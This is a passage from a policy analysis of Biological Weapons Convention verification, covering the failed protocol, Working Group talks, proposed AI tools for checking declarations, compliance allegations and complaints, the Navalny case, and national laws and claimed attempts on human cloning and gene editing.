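How much the random visits would have added depends on how often inspectors came and how likely a visit was to expose an illicit site. Suppose, using invented figures, that inspectors made 100 random visits a year among 1,000 declared sites, and that a visit to an illicit site had a one in four chance of exposing it. An illicit site would then have a 2.5 per cent chance of being exposed each year, and about a 22 per cent chance over ten years. That is just above the 20 per cent that was enough to deter cheating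 in the earlier example, where punishment was certain. If only one in four exposed cheats were punished, deterrence would require a chance of exposure above 80 per cent, far more than these visits would provide.

Random visits would also miss any site that a government had not declared. The protocol relied on investigations for those sites, and someone would have to request them using evidence from elsewhere. So the United States was probably right that routine visits would seldom find a secret weapons programme. Its conclusion that the protocol was worse than nothing was less convincing. The strongest argument for that conclusion is that a visit that found nothing might lead other governments to drop a justified suspicion. That could happen, but intelligence agencies that distrusted the protocol as much as the American ones did were unlikely to be reassured so easily.

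During the negotiations, the American delegation had also helped to narrow the declarations and make the visits less intrusive, then rejected the result partly because it was weak. A stronger protocol would have detected more violations but also exposed more sensitive information, so it is not clear that any version would have satisfied both American objections.

The other parties could have gone ahead without the United States, but they chose not to because a system that left out the world's largest biotechnology industry would have been obviously incomplete. Several of them also disliked parts of the draft, and the American refusal meant they did not have to block it themselves. The negotiating group ended its talks in August without agreeing on a report. In December, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the conference had to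 suspend its work for a year.

Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, describes the discussion of verification since then as largely stagnant, and notes that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible. Meanwhile, the technology has advanced. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, points to open-source information and microbial forensics, which can help trace where a germ came from, as tools that may be available now but were not when the Ad Hoc Group was negotiating. He also sees a gap between what is technically possible and how governments regard it. The old objections about access would also apply to many of the new tools.

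### The Working Group since 2022

The review conference of 2022 put verification back on the agenda by placing it in a package. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists seven topics, of which "compliance and verification" is the fourth. The others are:

- international cooperation
- scientific developments
- confidence-building
- national implementation
- help for states under biological attack
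- the treaty's organisation and finances.

The group decides by consensus. It had 60 working days over four years and had used 55 of them by the end of August 2026.

A package lets governments trade concessions. States that mainly want technology and training can withhold agreement on security measures until they get that help, and states that mainly want security measures can withhold the help until they get those measures. A package also lets a dispute about one topic hold up all the others. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates insisted that the two new bodies in the package mirror each other, because some wanted cooperation and science to have equal prominence.

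Under the draft, one body would advise on science. A large Review Group of experts would discuss developments and report to the parties every year, and the review conference would appoint a Reporting Committee of up to 25 from government nominees. Temporary groups could study particular questions. The experts are supposed to act as individuals, and delegates argued over how to keep them independent of the governments that nominate them. Delegates also disagreed about whether only the review conference, which meets every five years, could start a temporary group. Waiting for the conference would be far too slow for an urgent question.

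The other body would arrange cooperation and assistance under Article X, with a small steering group, a wider advisory group and a trust fund. India recalled in August 2026 that the fund was originally going to be financed by members' compulsory dues. To get consensus, negotiators had made contributions voluntary, which made the fund more reliant on donors. The United States then objected to accepting money from anyone but states parties, which would exclude the European Union. According to CBW Events, the Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not.

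Sanctions have been even harder to agree on, because they revive the old dispute over who may refuse to export equipment. On 21 August delegates agreed to recall earlier statements against transfer restrictions that are inconsistent with the convention, and to urge states to avoid hampering each other's development. They then disagreed over whether national rules on transfers had to be consistent with "the Convention" or with the convention "including" Article X. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the United States, France, Germany and Japan were on one side and Iran, Cuba and Belarus on the other. The chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, pointed out that the convention already includes all its articles. But the states that wanted the extra words hoped to use them in later arguments about export controls, and their opponents knew this.

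The draft would have the next review conference, in 2027, create another working group to discuss verification. It would not set up inspections or require declarations. Governments disagreed about what the group should discuss. In February the United States wanted to limit the discussion to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy existing stocks. Other governments wanted to include the bans on transfers and assistance, and some wanted to verify Article X as well, so that a refusal to share technology could count as a breach. Delegates also disagreed about whether every measure had to be legally binding. Some argued that a voluntary system could not work, and others that a binding core could have voluntary additions.

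A Dutch compromise on 21 August settled most of the dispute over scope. The future group would discuss forbidden activities, agents and toxins and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery, roughly in the order of Article I. This was real progress by the standards of the previous 25 years, but in 2026 governments were still negotiating the agenda for a discussion that VEREX's scientists had largely finished by 1993.

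In December 2025 the group ran out of time on page 21 of a 29-page draft, as CBW Events (2025) reports. Delegates had agreed 75 per cent of the text, formally or informally, by the end of the February session. By the end of August they had agreed 93.5 per cent, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft is further from finished than these figures suggest, because the remaining text covers the worst disputes, including export controls, the trust fund, the role of consensus and the powers of the annual meeting. All the agreed passages are also provisional. If the whole package fails, no government has to stand by any of them, and on the first day in August several delegations reopened passages they had already accepted in informal talks.

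CBW Events thinks a deal is possible, because negotiators usually save their final compromises for the last days. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was also optimistic, but warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding" and that governments would not repeat it. A few delegates are privately wondering whether a different forum would work better. CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol, which has no equivalent of Article X to dispute. But the protocol covers only the use of biological weapons, so using it would not help inspectors find a hidden factory. UNODA has scheduled the group's last session for 7 to 11 December 2026, and the annual meeting of parties follows on 14 December.

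### What AI could add

In September 2025 President Donald Trump promised the UN General Assembly that his government would organise other countries to make the BWC effective, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not specify what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen when it raised an alarm. Russia called the idea "brilliant". In early December Fluegel noted that the American government had done nothing further. He thought diplomats should treat the speech as a political opening and worry less about its technical content. The speech did offer an opening, since the American government had resisted verification for decades, but its delegates were still questioning language about legally binding measures in the 2026 sessions.

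*Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a SIPRI paper (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), gives the most detailed account of what such software might do. It focuses on three kinds of records.

Declarations are the easiest case. States submit their yearly CBM reports as a mix of scanned forms and free text, often with information from several ministries. A language model could extract the names and activities of laboratories into a common format, then flag a facility that was listed the previous year but is missing from this year's report, or a citation of the wrong law. Smith and colleagues mainly have in mind a government checking its own report before sending it. Other governments could run the same comparison on the reports they receive, which would save them a lot of tedious work.

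Trade data are harder to process. Export control lists contain conditions and nested exceptions, and general AI assistants often misclassified products when users gave them a list and a description. Better models will probably make fewer such mistakes. Governments are also trying systems trained for this task. A South Korean agency has used one to do an initial sort of nuclear exports, but officials still have to make the decisions. For verification, the most promising use would be to compare what suppliers sold to a country with what its declared laboratories could plausibly need. UN inspectors did this by hand for Iraq, and software could do it for many countries at once if exporters shared their records.

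Laboratories now keep digital logs of their stocks, equipment and staff access. Software can learn what is normal for a site and flag unusual patterns, and drug manufacturers already use similar tools to spot faults. In a laboratory, a human inspector could use the flags to decide which records to read first. Smith and colleagues also discuss distributed ledgers, which are shared databases that make it obvious if somebody alters an old entry. A ledger cannot show whether an entry was true when someone made it.

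That last point applies to most of these tools. When a government writes the records, software that checks them for consistency partly measures how carefully the government wrote them. It will find an honest ministry's clerical errors more easily than a determined cheat's lies. Supplier records and satellite images are more useful against a cheat because the government doesn't produce them, but Smith and colleagues regard AI verification from such sources as still largely conceptual. Much of the open data is incomplete, and a change in a laboratory's publications or purchases usually has an innocent explanation. Because lawful sites far outnumber illicit ones, most alarms would be false.

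Even very good software could not determine a laboratory's purpose from its data, because Article I makes the same culture lawful for a vaccine and unlawful for a weapon, and the purchase orders may be identical. A model might estimate which purpose was more likely, and this could help an inspector decide whom to interview. But a government accused on the basis of that estimate would reasonably ask to see the reasoning and the data. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026) accepts that people would have to make the final judgement on compliance, and argues that the system's legitimacy would depend on international cooperation and common standards.

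The hardest part of Trump's promise may be making a system that "everyone can trust". If an American company trained it partly on American intelligence, Russia and China could not check why it had flagged one of their institutes, just as the Soviet Union could not have checked the Pentagon's classified rules on missile tests. If the parties trained it together on open data, they could all inspect it, but it would have less information to draw on. They could at least test it better than anyone tested the visits of the 1990s. Volunteers could plant false entries in real records, and a neutral team could count how many the software caught and how many honest laboratories it flagged. A good result would help build trust, but it would not show how well the system worked against a government that had studied it.

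Access remains a political problem. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that the American proposal could improve how the parties collect and compare information, but cannot create a verification regime they have not agreed to. The treaty has no body that could receive an alarm, ask for an explanation and send someone to look. Software cannot get around a refusal to let inspectors in, because the most useful laboratory records are inside the same buildings, and a government that fears what an inspector might learn there has much the same reason to withhold the records.

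## What states declare about themselves and allege about each other

The only records that BWC parties exchange every year are the CBM reports, which each government writes about itself. According to CBW Events (2025), 106 parties sent one in 2023 and 113 did in 2024. The 2024 figure was a record, but only about 60 per cent of the membership. The BWC Implementation Support Unit had already received 108 by 12 September 2025, so that year's total was probably higher.

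Daniel Feakes, who runs the unit, told delegates in August 2025 that 35 parties had never sent a report, down from 62 in 2020, while 63 had sent one in each of the past six years (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025, an automatic transcript). He said that many of the officials who prepare the reports are new to the job, and that some have no legal power to make other ministries give them information. Lack of capacity is therefore a reasonable explanation for many of the gaps, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, but a poor one for North Korea, which reported in 1990 that it had nothing to declare and has sent nothing since.

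A government can publish its report or restrict it to other parties. About 65 per cent of the reports received by mid-August 2025 were restricted, which left about 36 open to the public, from fewer than a fifth of the treaty's members. Governments can read all the reports, but at a workshop in 2024, when Feakes's unit polled about 60 of the national officials responsible for the BWC, 59 per cent said they never or hardly ever looked at other countries' reports. Only 7 per cent said they looked regularly. *BWC Confidence Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists the lack of analysis and the restricted access among the reasons CBMs have achieved less than they might have.

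### Why a false report costs nothing

Sending a CBM report is a political commitment, so lying in one does not itself break the treaty. Feakes reminded delegates that CBMs are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", and that they were not designed for judging compliance. Nobody checks the reports, so a government that lied would risk exposure only if another government already knew the truth and was willing to say so.

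The Soviet Union took part in the CBM exchange from its first year, 1987, but its reports did not disclose Biopreparat's weapons work. In 1991 the parties added a form on past offensive programmes. Russia used it in 1992 to acknowledge offensive work between 1946 and March 1992, but Britain and the United States considered the account badly incomplete. Boris Yeltsin had publicly admitted the programme before Russia submitted the form, so the CBMs had done little to bring about the admission.

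According to the US State Department, Russia's later reports on its biodefence work have consistently declared "nothing new". China has sent a report every year since 1989 and has never disclosed an offensive programme, although the State Department believes it had one from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. If so, China has been among the most regular reporters in the system while omitting the most important item for more than 35 years. But its reports may be accurate, and nothing in the CBM system would help another government determine whether they are.

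CBMs are more useful to governments that have nothing to hide. A state that lists a new high-security laboratory before a neighbour finds it by satellite removes one cause of suspicion. But this works only if other governments read the report, and most apparently don't.

### What the United States alleges

The most detailed public accusations appear in the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), an annual report required by American law. This edition covers 2024. American intelligence agencies supply most of the evidence, and some findings appear only in secret annexes.

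The department reports a "violation" when the United States has determined that a state broke its obligations, and a "compliance concern" when it has reason to think so but the facts or the law remain uncertain. The August 2005 edition, published two years after the invasion of Iraq, is a useful comparison.

| State | 2005 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Violation | Violation |
| North Korea | Violation | Violation |
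| China | Violation | Compliance concern |
| Iran | Violation | Compliance concern |
| Cuba | Suspected, on unclear evidence | Not named under the BWC |
| Syria (signatory only) | Suspected of developing weapons | Not named under the BWC |

In 2025 the U.S. Department of State alleged that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme, never dismantled it, and can now produce and deploy biological weapons. It also says that Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. The department believes that North Korea has a national offensive programme and has had some capability since at least the 1960s. In both cases the department publishes its conclusions but very little of the intelligence behind them. Most of the public evidence on North Korea concerns what its scientists could do, such as edit genes, which many countries without biological weapons can also do.

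The department is concerned about China's military research on marine toxins and the lack of evidence that China destroyed what it made in its earlier programme. It adds that China can probably use publicly available AI tools for work with weapons applications. Many other states can do the same, so this is a poor reason to suspect China in particular.

The department thinks Iran has kept the option of turning lawful research into a weapon on demand, but it does not know whether Iran's leaders ordered anyone to preserve that option. Under the American definition, a biological weapons programme is an effort that the leadership has approved, so the department needs only evidence of that approval to turn its concern into a finding.

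The American report also seems to make a simpler mistake, about Iran's CBM reports. It says Iran has sent only two since 2011, in 2016 and 2021. The Implementation Support Unit lists Iran among the states that reported in at least three of the past five years, including 2025. Even allowing for the 2025 report, which came too late for the American edition, the two counts differ by at least one. The unit is more likely to be right because it receives the reports. The mistake does not much affect the rest of the case against Iran, but any party could have looked up the fact, whereas nobody outside the American government can check the intelligence.

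### How such findings have held up

Later events have tested only a few American accusations. In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that the Soviet Union was maintaining an offensive biological programme and had helped to use toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Defectors and Yeltsin later confirmed the first claim. The second depended heavily on the "yellow rain" samples, which turned out to be mostly bee droppings. The administration made both claims with similar confidence, so its confidence was a poor guide to which one was true.

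The accusation against Cuba faded without any inspection. In 2002 John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, said that Cuba had at least a limited offensive research effort. By 2004 US intelligence agencies had reviewed their evidence and concluded that it was unclear whether Cuba had, or had ever had, such an effort. The 2010 edition reported no sign of prohibited work there.

The findings on China and Iran also became weaker after 2005. Nobody inspected either country's laboratories in the meantime, so the most likely explanation is that American analysts began to demand better evidence, perhaps because they had been so wrong about Iraq's mobile factories. Even the finding on Russia has changed. For much of the 2010s the State Department said it was unclear whether Russia was complying, and in 2021 it again found Russia in violation. Outsiders cannot tell whether it had acquired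 new evidence or changed how it judged the old evidence.

All four states named in the 2025 edition are American adversaries, and the department found the United States in full compliance. Hostile states may well be more likely to want these weapons, but the United States also spies on them more and risks less diplomatic damage by accusing them. A country's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it is innocent. The accusations probably deserve the most weight where independent evidence supports them, as it does for the Soviet origins of the Russian programme.

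The accused governments deny the allegations. Russian officials say that their work is defensive. In 2015 analysts suggested that a pesticide institute in Pyongyang could produce anthrax, and North Korea responded by inviting the whole US Congress to visit. The offer was hardly serious, and no inspection followed. A guilty government can issue a denial as easily as it can file a false CBM report, and an innocent one has no obvious way to make its denial more convincing, because the treaty has no inspectors it could invite.

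### What satellites show at Sergiyev Posad

Satellite images offer one way to check these claims without relying on either government. In October 2024 The Washington Post published an analysis of commercial images of a military site at Sergiyev Posad, north-east of Moscow, where Soviet scientists once worked on viruses as weapons. It found that builders began renovating the old laboratories and putting up ten new buildings, with more than 250,000 square feet of space in total, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Several of the new buildings had features that specialists associate with laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens, such as large numbers of air-handling units on the roof. The State Department says the work continued in 2024.

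The images are good evidence that Russia is spending heavily on high-containment biology at a site with a history of weapons work and military security, but they cannot show what the laboratories are for. Russian officials have said that scientists there will study viruses such as Ebola to defend the country against epidemics and bioterrorism. Defensive research of that kind would need the same containment as weapons work.

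The images could still help check Russia's CBM reports, which should list such laboratories. If the new buildings open and Russia continues to report nothing new, other governments can ask about that specific omission without revealing a secret source.

### Cuba's complaint under Article V

Governments that suspect a breach can ask for a formal meeting of the parties under Article V. Cuba was the first to do so, in 1997. It alleged that an American aircraft had released an insect pest of crops, *Thrips palmi*, over Cuba on 21 October 1996, and that farmers had found the insects in Matanzas province that December. The United States confirmed the flight. The aircraft was a State Department crop-duster on its way to destroy drug crops in Colombia. But the United States said the pilot had released only smoke, so that a nearby Cuban airliner could see him.

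The parties met in Geneva that August and asked a British diplomat, Ian Soutar, to lead a group that would examine the evidence. Twelve governments sent comments, and most saw no proven link between the flight and the insects. The pest had been spreading through the Caribbean for about a decade, so it could easily have reached Cuba without a deliberate release. In December Soutar reported that the group could not reach a definitive conclusion because of the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time.

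Soutar's panel had no power to visit the fields, interview the pilot or order tests. The parties met ten months after the flight. Investigators who arrived within weeks might have mapped the infestation against the flight path, much as Meselson's team mapped the Sverdlovsk anthrax cases against the wind, although the insects would have quickly blurred the pattern as they bred and spread. Cuba did get a hearing and a written answer within six months, and the procedure let both governments argue the case in public, but it had no means of settling the dispute.

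### Russia's complaints about laboratories in Ukraine

The second formal complaint of this kind came from Russia and had far more political weight behind it. In March 2022, two weeks into its invasion of Ukraine, Russia claimed to have found evidence of an American biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The Pentagon had supported laboratories in Ukraine under a 2005 agreement, as part of an effort to secure dangerous pathogens and improve the detection of outbreaks in former Soviet countries. Ukraine and the United States denied that the work had anything to do with weapons, and a UN official told the Security Council that month that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

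Russia asked for a meeting under Article V in June 2022, and the parties met in Geneva that August and September. The United States and Ukraine answered Russia's questions, Russia said it was not satisfied, and the meeting ended without consensus on who was right.

In October Russia became the first state to formally invoke Article VI, asking the Security Council to set up a commission of all fifteen members to investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even without the vetoes.

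The three opponents called the allegations disinformation and said that they had already been answered at the Geneva meeting. Some of the states that abstained thought Russia's evidence was too weak to justify an investigation. India said that the parties should deal with such matters through consultation, and called for a legally binding verification protocol. The abstentions are a better guide to how strong Russia's case was than the three votes against, because the United States would have opposed an investigation of itself whatever the evidence, while several of the states that abstained had no particular wish to side with the Americans.

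Russia has continued to press the accusation. The article *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that Tulsi Gabbard, as she was leaving her post as US Director of National Intelligence in June 2026, published material about some 40 American-backed laboratories in Ukraine that studied various pathogens. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, complained that neither the United States nor Ukraine had answered Russia's questions, and took this as a sign that they could not dispute the facts.

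*New Evidence Points to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine* (2026), from the state outlet Sputnik, reports that Lieutenant General Alexey Rtishchev, who commands Russia's chemical and biological defence troops, argued that the laboratories' collections did not match Ukraine's health problems. He said that rubella, diphtheria and tuberculosis were rising there, while the laboratories held large stocks of agents such as those that cause cholera and tularemia. He concluded that Ukraine had been trying to develop components of biological weapons.

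The mismatch does not support that conclusion. A programme to secure dangerous pathogens would naturally concentrate on them, and Ukraine had inherited collections of them from Soviet public health institutes. Rtishchev also cited projects on African swine fever and on the animals that carry anthrax and tularemia, but these diseases occur in the region and a veterinary service has good reason to study them. Stocks far larger than research or diagnosis could use would be evidence of a breach, as Iraq's growth medium was, but a list of pathogens without quantities and purposes is not.

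The United States faces some of the same difficulty when it points to Russian research on dangerous viruses, because it too is asking others to infer a purpose from dual-use work. The US case is stronger, since Russia inherited an offensive programme that a Russian president acknowledged and has never opened the military institutes that ran it.

One part of Russia's complaint could lead to a sensible rule that CBM reports should cover military biological laboratories that states operate abroad. Russia has proposed this and, according to CBW Events, was still pressing other delegations to consider it in August 2026. These reports would be as hard to check as other CBM reports, but they would have let the United States describe its work in Ukraine in advance, in a form that every party had agreed to.

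The United States has not taken its accusation against Russia to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The State Department records no discussions with Russia about BWC compliance in 2024. The United States imposed sanctions instead, listing three Russian government bodies and four companies in May 2024 for their links to chemical and biological weapons. States that accuse a permanent member of the Council have to impose any penalties themselves.

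### The poisoning of Alexei Navalny

In February 2026 five European governments accused Russia of breaching the BWC without going through the Council. In the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), they announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin that occurs naturally in South American frogs, in samples from the body of Alexei Navalny. Navalny, the most prominent opponent of President Vladimir Putin, had died in a Russian prison on 16 February 2024. The governments also accused Russia of breaching the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they wrote only to the OPCW, which implements that treaty.

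The governments said that the tests had "conclusively" confirmed the toxin, but that poisoning was "highly likely" to have caused Navalny's death. They blamed the Russian state because it had held him and therefore had the means, the motive and the opportunity. They also pointed to two earlier attacks with Novichok nerve agents, in Salisbury in 2018 and against Navalny himself in 2020. If the laboratory result is right, the rest of their argument is persuasive, since it is hard to think of an innocent way for a South American frog toxin to reach a man in an Arctic prison. But the governments did not publish the test data or explain how they had obtained the samples, so outsiders have to take the result on trust. Russia maintains that Navalny died of natural causes.

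Possessing epibatidine does not by itself breach the BWC, because pharmacologists use small amounts of it in research. Using it to kill a prisoner would leave no doubt about the hostile purpose. The poison was probably made in a laboratory rather than extracted from a frog, but Article I covers toxins from either source.

Barry de Vries, a German-based specialist in international law, explains in the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) why the five nevertheless preferred the chemical treaty. Toxins are chemicals, so both treaties cover them, but the BWC offered only voluntary consultations or a complaint that Russia could veto. The OPCW has inspectors and an Executive Council in which no member has a veto. OPCW members can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, or help after an attack, which allows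 the Director-General to investigate. They can also suspend a violator's rights, as they did with Syria's vote in 2021.

This route exists only because toxins fall under both treaties. A state that accused Russia of using a bacterium or a virus could not take the case to the OPCW. It could ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate, but his team would need Russia's consent. The chemical treaty has gaps even for toxins. De Vries notes that its lists leave out many toxins, so states do not have to declare these routinely or open the places that make them to regular inspection.

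De Vries wrote on 10 March that it was unclear whether the five governments meant their letter as a request for either procedure, since they had mentioned neither in public. He notes that governments have been reluctant to request challenge inspections in such cases. In Syria they relied instead on special missions under the Director-General's general authority, and the same could happen here. Russia would be legally required to cooperate, but so was Syria, which did not always do so.

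The two Novichok cases suggest what the accusers can expect. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the British and German findings, Western governments expelled diplomats and imposed sanctions, and Russia continued to deny everything. The OPCW's members never suspended Russia's rights, but in November 2023 they declined for the first time to re-elect it to the Executive Council. By then the invasion of Ukraine probably mattered more to most of them than the poisonings.

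## Human cloning and heritable gene editing: national laws and known attempts

Governments regularly accuse each other of making biological weapons, but none seems to have accused another of cloning people. The likely offenders are doctors, universities and companies, so a treaty would mostly require each state to control those on its own territory. Many states have done this without a treaty. The attempt to write a worldwide treaty failed, even though hardly any government defended cloning babies.

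### How the UN failed to ban something nearly every state opposed

Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 by putting the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell into an egg whose nucleus they had removed. Reproductive cloning and research cloning both begin this way, but in research cloning scientists take stem cells from the embryo and destroy it. People who believe human life begins with the embryo can therefore find research cloning worse.

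In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly for a treaty against reproductive cloning. By autumn 2003 the Assembly's members had proposed two rival drafts, listed in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* (2002). Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other states wanted to ban all human cloning. Belgium and 13 others, including China, Japan and the United Kingdom, wanted to ban reproductive cloning and let each country decide whether to allow cloning for research.

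According to *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois 2017), some states could not accept the draft that banned only reproductive cloning because they feared it would implicitly endorse research cloning, while states that wanted the research could not accept the draft that banned both. In November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, proposed postponing the question for two years. The Assembly's legal committee agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. All 14 sponsors of the narrower draft voted to postpone, presumably because they expected to lose a vote on the drafts.

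The Assembly took the subject up again in 2004, but by November the committee had given up on a treaty and settled for a declaration. In the text, the Assembly calls on governments to ban every form of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. Nigeria welcomed the declaration as a step towards a complete ban. South Africa argued that research cloning was consistent with the declaration because it aims to protect life. The Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent, so only 44 per cent of the UN's members voted for it.

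Many of the states that voted against the declaration still opposed reproductive cloning. According to the United Nations record of the debate, China, France and India said so, and Singapore's delegate said governments were still unanimous on that point. Norway banned both kinds of cloning at home but voted against the declaration because it lacked consensus. Spain sponsored the total ban in 2003 but voted against the declaration after a change of government.

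The obvious lesson is to ban what everyone opposes and leave the rest for later. Britain did this in 1968 by separating biological weapons from chemical ones, and got a treaty within four years. Sixty-three science academies recommended the same approach to cloning (Lorenzi, *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*). The United Nations University (2007) still thought a ban on reproductive cloning, with research left to each country, had the best political prospects.

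But a narrow treaty has to be acceptable to the states that want a broad one. The BWC committed its parties to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, so a government that wanted both bans could treat it as a first step. There was no agreed second step towards banning research cloning, because Britain and Belgium wanted to allow it permanently. Opponents of research cloning also had reason to think that few governments would return to the subject once reproductive cloning was illegal. They preferred no treaty to one that might settle the debate in favour of allowing research cloning.

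UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, also failed to produce a binding ban on reproductive cloning. Its bioethics experts recommended one in 2008, withdrew the recommendation in 2009 and revived it in 2010. Government delegates doubted that national positions had changed, and in 2011 the experts could not agree among themselves. Langlois points out that their insistence on consensus gave every member a veto. In 2015 the experts again called for a ban, and this time the delegates approved, but nobody began drafting one.

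### What national laws forbid

More countries outlawed reproductive cloning while these talks were failing. *Dim chance for global cloning ban*, an early report from the Center for Public Integrity, cites a UNESCO count of fewer than 30 states with bans. By 2007 more than 50 had them, according to Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*. About 140 UN members still had no such law, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN report calls for worldwide ban on human cloning*.

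*Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) examined 30 countries and found that all of them either prohibited reproductive cloning or had no rule on it. The countries were as divided as the UN on research cloning, with 17 not permitting it and the other 13 possibly allowing it. Some of those 13 had only left a gap in their laws. Finland's law, for example, defined an embryo as the result of fertilisation, which excluded cloned embryos.

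A British court revealed a similar gap in November 2001, when it ruled that the country's embryo law did not cover cloned embryos. Less than three weeks later, Parliament made reproductive cloning a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Pattinson and Caulfield expected other countries without cloning laws to react just as quickly if somebody tried to clone a person there. If they are right, a count of existing laws understates the legal risk to anyone planning an attempt.

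The United States has no federal law against human cloning. The House of Representatives voted for a total ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never passed one, because senators who opposed reproductive cloning disagreed about whether to allow cloning for research. Some states have their own bans. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says nobody may attempt reproductive cloning without its permission, which is a real obstacle for an American clinic but weaker than a criminal law.

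A much larger survey covers heritable genome editing. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) looked at 106 countries, found that 96 had some relevant policy, and sorted the policies by what they allowed. *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6* quote the rules they found and show how they classified each country. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* summarises the results.

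| Policy | Editing to produce a child | Editing embryos, eggs or sperm in the laboratory only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited with exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| No policy on this use | 18 | 56 |

The survey correctly emphasises that 96 per cent of the countries with a relevant policy prohibit editing to produce a child, but those 75 countries make up only about 70 per cent of the sample and fewer than 40 per cent of the world's states. Two of the survey's four authors work for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns for strict rules, but the team published the texts behind its decisions, so readers can check them.

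Some of the prohibitions are weaker than the table suggests. Baylis and colleagues count Benin because its law forbids any method of assisted reproduction that it does not list, although its drafters may not have had gene editing in mind. Colombia and Panama, which they place among the countries with exceptions, exempt the uses that companies say they want. Colombia's criminal code exempts treatment, and Panama's exempts the removal of a serious genetic illness. After a critic disputed the classification of France, Japan and Mexico, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) replied in *Response to Levrier* that they had classified the texts as written and had not tried to predict how courts or legislatures might treat them. That is sensible for a survey, but a company choosing where to open a clinic would care about those predictions.

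Countries can ban heritable editing or cloning without joining the Oviedo Convention. The convention has 29 parties, so at least 46 of the 75 countries that prohibit heritable editing are not bound by it, including Argentina, Brazil and Canada. Many countries outside the convention also ban cloning. Germany did so in 1990, before Dolly the sheep was born. The treaty can still fill a gap in national law. In 2004 Portugal had no cloning law of its own but had ratified both the convention and its cloning protocol.

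### Claims of cloned babies and a fraud

On 27 December 2002 Brigitte Boisselier, who ran the company Clonaid, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. Clonaid was linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity. Boisselier promised independent DNA tests comparing the child with the person she was supposedly cloned from, which could have settled the matter within days. Ten days later the journalist organising the tests suspended the effort because he had no access to the family, and said the announcement might be a hoax. Clonaid later claimed several more births but never produced any evidence.

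Two fertility doctors made similar claims. Severino Antinori, an Italian, said in 2002 that a woman was pregnant with a clone due in January 2003. He never presented the child. In January 2004 Panayiotis Zavos, who worked in the United States, said he had transferred a cloned embryo to a woman, and a few weeks later he reported that she was not pregnant. Zavos may have been telling the truth about the failure, but he offered no independent proof that the embryo was a clone.

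The claims of Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean scientist, were much harder to dismiss. He reported in the journal Science in 2004 that he had taken stem cells from a cloned human embryo. In 2005 he reported 11 more sets of cells, each matched to a patient. His university investigated after Korean journalists and young scientists raised doubts, and in January 2006 concluded that he had fabricated the results in both papers. His team had used more than 2,000 human eggs. A court later gave him a suspended sentence for embezzlement and buying eggs illegally.

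When the UN chose a declaration over a treaty in 2004 and early 2005, the fraud had given delegates good reason to believe that scientists could already clone human embryos for research. Nobody convincingly produced stem cells from cloned human embryos until 2013, when Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon succeeded. Two other groups repeated the work with adult cells a year later. Mitalipov's team was not trying to produce a child, and pointed out that it had tried for years to clone monkeys without a single birth.

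### What the cloned monkeys show

Chinese scientists cloned monkeys a few years later. Liu and colleagues reported the first monkeys born by this method in *Cloning of Macaque Monkeys by Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* (2018). In January 2024, the same group reported a cloned rhesus monkey that was already more than three years old.

| Attempt | Cloned embryos made | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Pregnancies | Live births | Survived infancy |
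|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, cells from a foetus | 109 | 79 | 21 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 2018, cells from an adult | 192 | 181 | 42 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024, with a replacement placenta | 113 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

To copy a living adult, a clinic would have to start with that person's cells. In the 2018 experiment, 22 pregnancies from an adult's cells led to two births, and both infants died within about a day. Cells from a foetus worked better, but two thirds of those pregnancies also failed.

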